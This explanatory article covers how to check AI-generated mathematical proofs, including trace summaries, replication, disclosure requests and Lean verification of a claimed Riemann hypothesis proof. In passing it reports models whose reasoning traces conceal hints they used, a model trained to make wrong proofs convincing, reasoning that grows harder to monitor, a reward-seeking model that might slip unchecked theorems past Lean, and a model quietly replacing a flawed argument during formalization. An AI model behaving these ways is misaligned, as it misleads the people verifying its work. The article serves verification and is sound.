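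Prompts also show how much work a single request sets off. OpenAI released the prompt for one proof of a problem with a reputation for being hard. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. The prompt directed the model to delegate tasks to as many as 64 agents working in parallel, a known way of reducing false proofs and invented references. Because one prompt can start many agents, a record should support a claim of "one prompt" separately from a claim of "one agent".

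The number of attempts at the same problem matters, as do failures on other problems. If the company's screening lets through 2% of wrong proofs, and the model makes 100 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, the chance that at least one wrong proof gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A reader who sees only the surviving proof cannot tell whether it was produced this way. Repeated attempts also help a model that can solve the problem, so a high count does not prove error, but it does mean the screening must be much stricter.

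Totals and averages are poor substitutes for a record of each problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented the August results, gives a total cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) needed to find the solutions. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, took the figure to be just under $2,000 for each problem, about ten times as much overall. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent such sums on without success.

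Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives a fuller record of a single result. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function that determine the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each took on part of the work. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked arguments, and the other two helped write the paper.

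This record supports the claim that the mathematics came from the model, because Sumner's input was mostly encouragement such as "keep going". A transcript would show the rest of Sumner's input and clarify how the run unfolded. Scientific American wrote that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a related question, whereas Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the attempt.

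The record is weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because the 13 checking agents were instances of the model that wrote it and probably share its blind spots. Some subagents also proved the result again from scratch, which is better evidence than another reading if they had not seen the original argument. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, studied the paper and wrote a concise version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Goldston was especially well placed to examine it because Claude's argument draws heavily on his work with three coauthors. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a Lean version.

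### Reasoning traces and their summaries

A finished proof leaves out the work that led to it. The model's reasoning trace may show that it tried to prove a lemma, failed, and then used it anyway, or that it tested a formula on a few numbers before stating it for all of them. A checker who finds such a passage knows which step to examine.

Few people could read a whole trace. Claude's two sessions on the zeta function produced 31 million output tokens, or about 23 million words by the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,550 hours, or 39 working weeks, to read them. A checker would instead search the trace for the lemmas that matter, or have a model summarize it.

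OpenAI has published only summaries and reconstructions of the model's reasoning. Each August result came with what the company calls a model's narration of its thinking process. Willison says that in this document the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished traces. In October the company released abridged summaries for ten of the 372 families of results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

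A trace summary is also a restatement, but it is harder to check than a restated proof, which readers can compare with the original. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare these summaries with the traces. A summary that presents the discovery as an orderly sequence of ideas may omit the failed attempts, which a checker most needs to see.

Even the full trace may leave out what led the model to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both did so less often on harder questions.

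If similar rates held for proofs, a trace that mentions no outside source would be only weak evidence that the model used none. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that the model took a lemma from a paper in its training data. If traces mention such borrowing 25% of the time when it happens, and never when it doesn't, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the chance only to about 43%. The rates may well be different for proofs, since a model can use a hint without writing anything down but can hardly do a long calculation that way. The experiment also used models from early 2025. It is still a reason to treat an unresolved doubt in a trace as good evidence that a step is weak, but not to rely much on the absence of doubts as evidence that a step is sound.

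Newer models' reasoning may be harder to follow. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also warned its board that human supervisors could become unable to understand such reasoning. OpenAI accuses the three of passing on sensitive information without following its procedures, but one of its research managers said he fully agreed with their recommendations. This concern applies directly to the August results, which came from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI has not named the October model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has the same problem.

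### Asking the model about its proof

A checker who can question the model can ask it to expand a step until each part is short enough to verify. The most useful answers are those the checker can confirm without trusting the model, such as an explicit calculation or the exact theorem in a cited paper.

The wording of the question matters, as it does for FaithSieve's formal checks. If a checker asks why n³ − n is divisible by 24 for odd n, the model may give a correct argument that does not use the manuscript's invalid step. The checker should ask about the step itself, preferably in a new conversation that does not mention the proof, so that an earlier answer does not bias the model toward accepting the step.

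A model may still defend a wrong step persuasively, much as OpenAI's sneaky prover learned to make wrong solutions convincing. A checker can measure how often this happens by planting errors in the proof, the same way one would test a grader. If the model convincingly defends 90% of sound steps and 60% of altered ones, a convincing defence raises the probability that a step is right from 90% to only about 93%.

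Once a proof is formalized, it no longer matters how persuasive the model is, but formalizing it can be a large project. After an OpenAI model resolved an Erdős conjecture about unit distances, the written proof took up 18 pages and a later Lean version took up 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, says the Lean version was so long mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. The Navier–Stokes proof went faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. A checker can begin by asking the model for a formal version of one important lemma. If the model cannot produce it, the proof may have a gap or Mathlib may lack something the proof needs, and the checker should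 ask which.

### Running the model again

Replication tests the claim that a model can solve a problem from a single prompt. If the model succeeds at least half the time, the probability of five failures in a row is at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five failures would therefore be strong evidence against a claim that the model solves the problem reliably, but much weaker evidence against a claim that it succeeded once, which is all a published proof requires.

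Replicating the October results would take fairly little computation, an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro each. The Navier–Stokes proof would be expensive to replicate, because it took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Either replication would need the same version of the model with web search switched off, because a later version could have seen the published proof in training, and a model with web search could find it online.

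A model can repeat a mistake, so getting the same proof from it again does not show that the proof is correct. To learn how often the model is wrong, a checker has to run it on other problems whose answers are available to the checker but not to the model. The checker then calculates the share of wrong proofs among those the model presents as complete. If the model attempts 100 problems and presents 40 proofs as complete, four of which are wrong, that share is 10%, regardless of the other 60 problems.

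Testing a model well enough to rule out even a 5% error rate takes about 60 correct proofs in a row, all graded by specialists. A model that errs 5% of the time would get all 60 right with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

The test problems should resemble the manuscript in field and length, and should include some false statements, since models often "prove" these. The result may still be too favourable, because problems that people have already solved are probably easier than open ones.

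### What the Advisory Group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. Business Standard reported that OpenAI formed the group, but AGMAI says that OpenAI approached some of AGMAI's members about an external advisory board and that they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group instead. The members are unpaid for this work and have no power over any company's decisions. Engadget described the October results as confirmed by the group, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

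On September 29, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) made recommendations based on more than 600 survey replies. It began by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. According to the mathematician Capucci (2026), it also said that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

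The group asked companies that carry on regardless to send papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands through journals and seminars as usual. If nobody understands a paper yet, the company should publish it with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Companies should also formalize proofs as far as possible, and say how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. The table compares three releases with these requests, although the two August releases came before the requests were made.

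| AGMAI's request | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Internal version of Astra | Research version of Claude | Withheld |
| Prompts | Not published | Described, with short quotations | Not published for individual problems |
| Summary of the reasoning | Model-written narration of each result | Model-written explanation | Ten of 372 families |
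| Time or cost | About $2,000 in total | 31 million output tokens | Average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Failures | Not disclosed | 650 failed ideas in the first session | About 4,000 problems posed, but no list of those unsolved |
| Formal version | All ten results | Yes | About 42% of main results |

In October, OpenAI only partly followed AGMAI's requests about reasoning, cost, failures and formalization, and did not follow the one about the model's name. Reports at the time said it had published no prompts, although Zvi quotes a general one. AGMAI also wanted the papers in a scholarly repository outside any AI company's control, but OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives. AGMAI had asked companies to support human understanding, and OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results. AHM (2026),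 a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, objected that the company had ignored the group's central premise by testing the problems on an internal model at all.

Even full compliance with AGMAI would leave a checker short of material, because it asks for only a summary of the model's chain of thought. Its encouragement to release the model's initial output is more useful. AGMAI also recommends that a model rewrite each proof in conventional style before publication, and the rewrite can fix an error without noting the change. A checker who has both versions can look for such fixes.

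### Why companies withhold traces and models

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning as reasons for hiding reasoning traces. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model is not trained to make its reasoning acceptable to readers, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered reasoning. Hiding traces protects a competitive advantage because rivals can train their own models on published ones. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says it is working to release the October model responsibly but has given no date.

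These are reasons not to give everyone everything. They are much weaker reasons not to let a few specialists read the passages about one lemma under a confidentiality agreement, or not to have company staff put a referee's questions to the model and return the unedited answers. Competitive advantage may also explain why OpenAI withheld the October prompts, but the company did publish the prompt that called for up to 64 agents. A company can count its failed attempts even if it keeps its methods secret and is cautious about releasing a model.

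### What to request, in order

This order suits a checker who wants to know whether a proof is correct and has to choose what to ask for. Someone judging a claim that the model worked alone should start with the prompts and a replication.

1. A formal version of the whole proof or, if that would take too long, of the lemmas on which the rest depends. It requires the least trust in the model and its owner.
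2. The number of attempts at this problem, every prompt and later message, and the list of comparable problems that the model failed to solve. The company can share these at little cost.
3. The model's first complete proof, before anyone edited it, with any objections that checking agents raised.
4. Answers to questions about particular steps, each from a new conversation, with some altered steps as controls.
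5. A test on problems that the checker has chosen, with known but unpublished answers. This says more about the model than about the manuscript, and specialists have to grade the results.
6. The passages of the raw trace that concern the most important lemmas, or the whole trace if the checker has the means to search it.
7. A summary of the trace, which can suggest where to start reading but is not evidence that a step is sound.

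## Checking a formal proof: its statement, its axioms and the checking program

A formal proof requires little trust in the model that produced it, but people still have to make sure that the kernel checked the right theorem. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). His 250,000 pages were a joke, but the code is real, and nobody is going to read all of it. With the following procedure, nobody has to:

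1. Read the formal statement of the theorem and every definition it uses.
2. List the axioms the proof relies on, and look for placeholders where a proof is missing.
3. Build the library on an isolated machine.
4. Export the finished proof to a plain data file.
5. Run several independently written checkers on that file.
6. Compare the theorem in the file with a statement that someone else wrote.

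Checking starts with the statement because a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useless, and because reading the statement may take an afternoon, while building a large library takes a lot of computing.

### Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on adding the theory of the zeta function and its relatives to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It is short:

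```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not". ℂ is the set of complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1, and s.re is the real part of s, the number a. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

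Every bracketed part after the first is a hypothesis, which the proof may use without proving it. A reader should check whether each hypothesis excludes too many cases and whether the conclusion is strong enough.

The first hypothesis depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. The zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about lie where this sum does not converge, so mathematicians extend the function to the remaining complex numbers by a standard method called analytic continuation. If the definition used the sum everywhere, the function would be zero at s = 3/4, because Mathlib gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge. A model could then disprove this different statement in a few lines and appear to have disproved the Riemann hypothesis.

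Mathlib instead builds the function from integrals. A reader does not need to follow the construction, because two theorems in the library show that the function equals the sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties. A reader can check other definitions in the same way, by looking for theorems that only the intended object could satisfy. Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for instance, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes, and faulty definitions would probably have hindered that proof.

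The second hypothesis excludes the trivial zeros, which Riemann's conjecture does not concern. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, start at 0, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. Changing that one symbol to ℂ, the complex numbers, would make the theorem useless. Every s would equal −2(n + 1) with n = −s/2 − 1, so no s would satisfy the hypothesis. The theorem would be true because it covered no cases, and the kernel would accept a proof of it a few lines long. Letting n be any integer would do no harm, because the only other values excluded would be 0 and the positive even numbers, where ζ is not zero.

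The third hypothesis, s ≠ 1, does not weaken the theorem. At s = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and ζ has no value there. But a function in Lean must return something for every input, and for s = 1 Mathlib's construction returns (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This value is about −0.98 and has no mathematical meaning. If the construction had returned 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and without the hypothesis the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Excluding s = 1 prevents this whatever the value is. Since −0.98 is not 0, the hypothesis is redundant in practice.

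Even the 1/2 in the conclusion needs a quick check, because its value depends on its type. The real part of s is a real number, so 1/2 is one half here. If both sides of the equation were natural numbers, Lean would round the division down to 0.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

Lean deliberately rounds some results and assigns arbitrary values to others, because every function has to return a value for every input. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero, so 1/0 = 0. Neither convention makes Lean inconsistent. For example, the rule that x times 1/x equals 1 requires x ≠ 0. But a statement that looks right to a mathematician can mean something else in Lean.

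A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. If σ(n) is the sum of all the divisors of n, including n itself, then n is perfect when σ(n) − 2n = 0. A formalizer might ask for a proof in Lean that some odd natural number n satisfies this equation. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the result would otherwise be negative, so n = 3 satisfies it, because σ(3) = 4 and 4 − 6 = 0. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and a problem open since antiquity would appear solved. Writing the condition as σ(n) = 2n avoids this error.

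Division causes similar trouble. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the equation 1/x = x has the solution 0 as well as 1 and −1, and a theorem that counts its solutions may be off by one. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, also open, is that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. If a formal version declares all the variables as natural numbers and doesn't convert them to fractions, 4/n rounds down to 0 whenever n is greater than 4. Taking x = y = z = 2 then gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and only n = 2, 3 and 4 are left to check.

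Some misstatements start with the person who posed the problem. Erdős problem 124 concerns sets of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, using each power of each number at most once. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a formal version to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, which found a proof that Lean accepted.

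The formal version allowed the zeroth power, which is 1, for each of the chosen numbers. With 3, 4 and 7, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of those before it, so by a known criterion every whole number is a sum of terms from the list. The harder version starts with the first powers, 3, 4 and 7, where this argument fails immediately. Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. The formal statement therefore matched a version Erdős had written, and Aristotle's proof of it was valid, but the harder version, which mathematicians had been unable to solve, was still open.

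People tend to notice a mistake that makes a formal statement false or too hard to prove, because the model fails or proves the opposite. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is harder to notice, because the resulting proof looks like a success. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company tries its model on 1,000 formalized open problems, 20 of which contain a mistake that makes them easy. If the model proves 90% of those 20 and 1% of the genuine problems, it returns 18 proofs of misstated problems and about 10 of genuine ones. Nearly two-thirds of its accepted proofs would then be of the wrong theorem, even though 98% of the statements were right. This effect is a good reason to reread a statement after a model has proved it, particularly if the proof is surprisingly short.

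### Axioms, placeholders and hidden assumptions

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those used only in lemmas it relies on indirectly. Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets us treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, lets us pick an element from any nonempty collection.

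An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will continue with a warning. The placeholder then appears in the list of axioms for every theorem that depends on it. The list also includes any axiom the author declared that the theorem depends on, whatever its name. Some proofs run a long calculation with Lean's compiler because it is faster than the kernel. This adds an axiom that the compiler calculated correctly. The method is legitimate, but whoever checks the proof must then trust a much larger program than the kernel.

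Alpöge wrote in his four-page note that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions" (quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested that claim and recorded in a public log that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

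The command does not report assumptions that are part of the theorem itself. For example, the Lean code in *RH demo* (Duran, 2025) proves that a bundle of "global assumptions" implies the Riemann hypothesis. Duran labels the result as conditional and says that the assumptions need outside verification. A theorem of the form "A implies B" can have a clean list of axioms even if A is as hard to prove as B. A less candid author could give the bundle a harmless name, such as `StandardSetup`, and put it in a file that few people open. Comparing the theorem with a separate statement of the intended result reveals the added assumptions, because "A implies the Riemann hypothesis" is a different statement from "the Riemann hypothesis".

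### Building and exporting the library

Other people can check a formal proof only if they can compile it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to put their code in a project, whose system files record the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses. Without that record, someone whose build fails cannot tell whether the proof is broken or Mathlib has changed since the proof was written.

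A Lean file can also run programs while it compiles, which mathematicians use to automate routine steps. A malicious file could use this ability to damage the computer, or to change the notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to mean. It could also try to add a theorem to the compiled library without having the kernel check it. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work could find such a shortcut without anyone intending it. Whoever checks the proof should therefore build the library on a machine with no network connection and nothing important on it.

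After the build, the person checking the proof can have the kernel recheck the compiled files, which is known as a replay. The next step is to export the proof from Lean as a long list of definitions, statements and proofs in their most basic form, with no code to execute. According to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), one of the system's main features is that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. A trick in the source code could still corrupt the export while Lean was writing it, but then either an independent checker would reject the faulty proof or the comparison of statements would reveal the altered theorem.

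### How the Riemann proof passed

Alpöge dates the argument for the general version of the hypothesis to November 16, and he released the code on November 20. On November 21 at 13:55, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement certifying the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it.

IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the whole text. It applies four criteria from a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog: the statement must be correct, the library must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. The post is dated November 12, eight days before the release, so nobody chose the criteria to suit this proof.

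Experts in Lean and number theory had already checked Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained identical export files, which is good evidence that the file came from that code rather than from a fault or manipulation on one machine. A new file then contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's 17 million lines could affect its meaning. Two programs confirmed that this statement was exactly the theorem in the export.

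The table combines the joint statement with press accounts of Sutherland's log. The latest update in those accounts is from November 22.

| Program | What it is | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The checker inside Lean | Replayed all 175,187 modules (files) |
| nanoda | A separate checker in the language Rust | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | A separate checker in Lean itself | Accepted all modules, five of them on a second run |
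| con-leche | A checker with a formal proof of its own reliability | Accepted the full export in just over three minutes, and compared statements |
| con-ron | Another checker with such a proof | Accepted the export |
| Comparator | A program that compares a theorem with a given statement | Confirmed that the theorem is Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis |

HeadTopics reports that the five modules that needed a second run of lean4lean had reached its limit on computing steps, and that they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Such a limit only stops a checker from running too long. A module that reaches it has been neither accepted nor rejected, so it can be run again with a higher limit without any risk that the change makes the checker accept an invalid proof.

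According to *Гипотеза Римана*, two checks in the log were still running on November 22, a day after the certification. One was the official kernel's pass over the full export, and the other was an end-to-end check of the whole process. The joint statement, however, already lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so someone else may have finished that run before Sutherland did. The discrepancy only slightly weakens the case for the proof, because nanoda and con-leche had accepted the same export by then and the official kernel had replayed the modules one at a time. Still, the communities declared "full confidence" before the most thorough public record was complete.

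Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This kind of test is most informative when the other statement uses different definitions. In 2002, for example, Jeffrey Lagarias published one that avoids complex numbers altogether. It asserts that for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

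For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. If a Lean proof derives this inequality from Mathlib's statement, a reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can instead read the inequality, which uses only divisors, fractions, exponentials and logarithms. The derivation gives no new reason to believe the steps of the original proof, since it relies on them.

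The joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's five theorems also include versions for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ, and these must be checked separately because the obvious wording is false. For example, the family includes (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), which is zero at s = 2πi/log 2, or about 9.06i, whose real part is 0. A correct statement must exclude such zeros, for instance by covering only those with a real part strictly between 0 and 1.

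A formal statement can also exclude too much. Excluding every real number s would not weaken the statement for ζ, because mathematicians already knew its real zeros. For Dirichlet L-functions, it would leave out the question of Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros just below 1 that number theorists spent decades trying to rule out. According to unwire.hk, the verified theorems cover the Dirichlet L-functions of every modulus and character, but menow.fr warns against presenting them as a proof for every family of L-functions.

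These checks established that the theorem holds without anyone having to understand why. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods, and that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines.

### Who checks the checker?

A computer program found the proof, and other programs accepted it. Hindustan Times argues that this is less "worryingly circular" than it seems at first sight, because an AI model and a proof checker work very differently. The model produces what seems likely to succeed, while the checker applies fixed rules regardless of what is likely. The newspaper also points out that Lean has had bugs, like any other software.

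In Lean, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check each use of the function, the kernel compares the input with what the function accepts, much as a spreadsheet might reject a name in a date column. The whole proof is a huge nest of such functions, and the kernel works through it in the same way whatever the theorem is about, so a mistake by Claude leads at worst to a rejection. Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

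An error in the kernel is far more serious. Suppose a kernel stored numbers in 64 bits without checking whether they fit. It might then accept that 2⁶⁴ = 0. Lean can also prove that 2⁶⁴ is greater than 0, and any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need only a few more lines. In a library of 17 million lines, a human reader would be very unlikely to find the line that exploited the bug.

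Independent checkers are the main protection, since one with different routines for arithmetic would probably reject 2⁶⁴ = 0. They may also provide better evidence than the official kernel, because Claude presumably ran Lean many times while writing the code and revised whatever Lean rejected. If the official kernel had a bug, this process could have accidentally produced a proof that relies on it. A checker that was not used in writing the proof is less likely to have a bug that the proof relies on.

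Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* is nearly right to conclude that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time, but the checkers are not fully independent. They read the same export and follow the same rules, and the author of one may have consulted the code of another. If Lean's logic itself allowed a contradiction, every correct implementation would allow it too, and adding more checkers would not help.

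The two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this problem. According to the joint statement, formal proofs guarantee that neither checker ever accepts an invalid proof, as long as the axioms of set theory do not contradict each other. Some such condition is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The condition is also mild, since nearly all of modern mathematics rests on set theory and a contradiction there would affect far more than one theorem.

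Still, a proof assistant had to check the formal proof about con-leche, and a bug in that assistant could have let a mistake through. A proof about a program also does not cover the processor that runs it, and usually does not cover the compiler that translated it. Running different checkers on different machines makes it very unlikely that such faults would lead them all to accept the same false theorem. For the Riemann proof, the remaining risk from such faults is much smaller than the risk that referees accept an incorrect proof in an ordinary paper.

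For most other results, the formal statement is the weaker point. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because Loeffler and Stoll, who had no stake in Alpöge's proof, had published a formal version the year before. An obscure theorem from OpenAI's October release is unlikely to have an independently written formal statement. If the model that produced the proof also wrote the statement, all the checkers in the table could accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

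The remedy is to have a specialist write the statement again, using only Mathlib and without looking at the model's version. Similarly, the organizers of Lean's public benchmark for formalization fix the statements in advance and use Comparator to accept or reject submissions, so a contestant cannot win by changing a statement.

Two people rarely formalize a theorem in exactly the same words, and Comparator would report a mismatch between their versions even if both were right. Someone can then write a short Lean proof that the model's theorem implies the specialist's, and run all the checkers on the combined result. If the attempt fails, the step where it gets stuck often shows which hypothesis the model added or which part of the claim it dropped.

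## Why a formal proof does not vouch for the written one

Once independent checkers have accepted a Lean proof of the right statement, there is little reason to doubt the theorem. Companies often publish a written proof alongside the Lean one. Lean checks only what is in the Lean files, so the Lean proof does not guarantee the written one, though readers may assume it does. The model that wrote the Lean files may have proved the theorem by a different argument, in which case no program has checked the argument that people will read.

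In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen distinguish two meanings of "autoformalization". One is proof search, where the model is given a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it finds any Lean proof of that statement without placeholders or extra axioms. The other is faithful translation of every definition, lemma and argument. Proof search is much easier, but anyone who only checks that the files compile can't tell its output from a faithful translation.

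### Two proofs that changed on the way into Lean

The simplest example in the paper is the cubic p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof gives its roots as −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once. It then concludes that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

because both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The theorem is true, but the proof has the roots the wrong way round, and the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The reason for the inequality is wrong too, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. At x = 0, the cubic equals 1 and the claimed product equals −1.

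Hansen and his coauthors gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who checked only that Lean accepted that proof would conclude that the written one was sound.

In the other example, the written proof is correct. For a real symmetric matrix A (a square table of numbers in which the entry aᵢⱼ equals aⱼᵢ), the trace of A², which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof switches to coordinates in which A has only its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace does not depend on the coordinates, so

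tr(A²) = λ₁² + … + λₙ² ≥ 0.

The model's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and used the symmetry directly:

tr(A²) = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1. The written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments work, but only the written one establishes that the trace of A² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so a later paper that needs this fact cannot cite the Lean proof for it.

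Such changes are to be expected because a model usually keeps revising its Lean proof, with the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the two arguments. If the written argument is invalid, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the model can succeed only by departing from that argument. A checker looking for errors therefore learns least from this procedure when the written proof contains one.

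### What OpenAI claimed about Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the written proof and the Lean version together on September 8. For a fluid with constant density, velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where f is an external force. The prize problem asks whether a motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI claims that it need not: a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force left over remains smooth.

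The official Navier-Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that solutions stay smooth, while C and D, which allow an external force, state that they can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Howlett wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Mathematicians are more interested in whether a fluid can break down without an external force, which remains an open question. There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI drew on work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, the company denies using Buckmaster's data and says his prompts could not have influenced the result.

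OpenAI's agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first ones launched. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once. GPT-6 Astra then formalized and checked the proof in another 17 hours. OpenAI describes the model behind the search as significantly more capable than Astra, so a weaker model formalized a stronger model's proof. A prose restatement is also least reliable in that situation.

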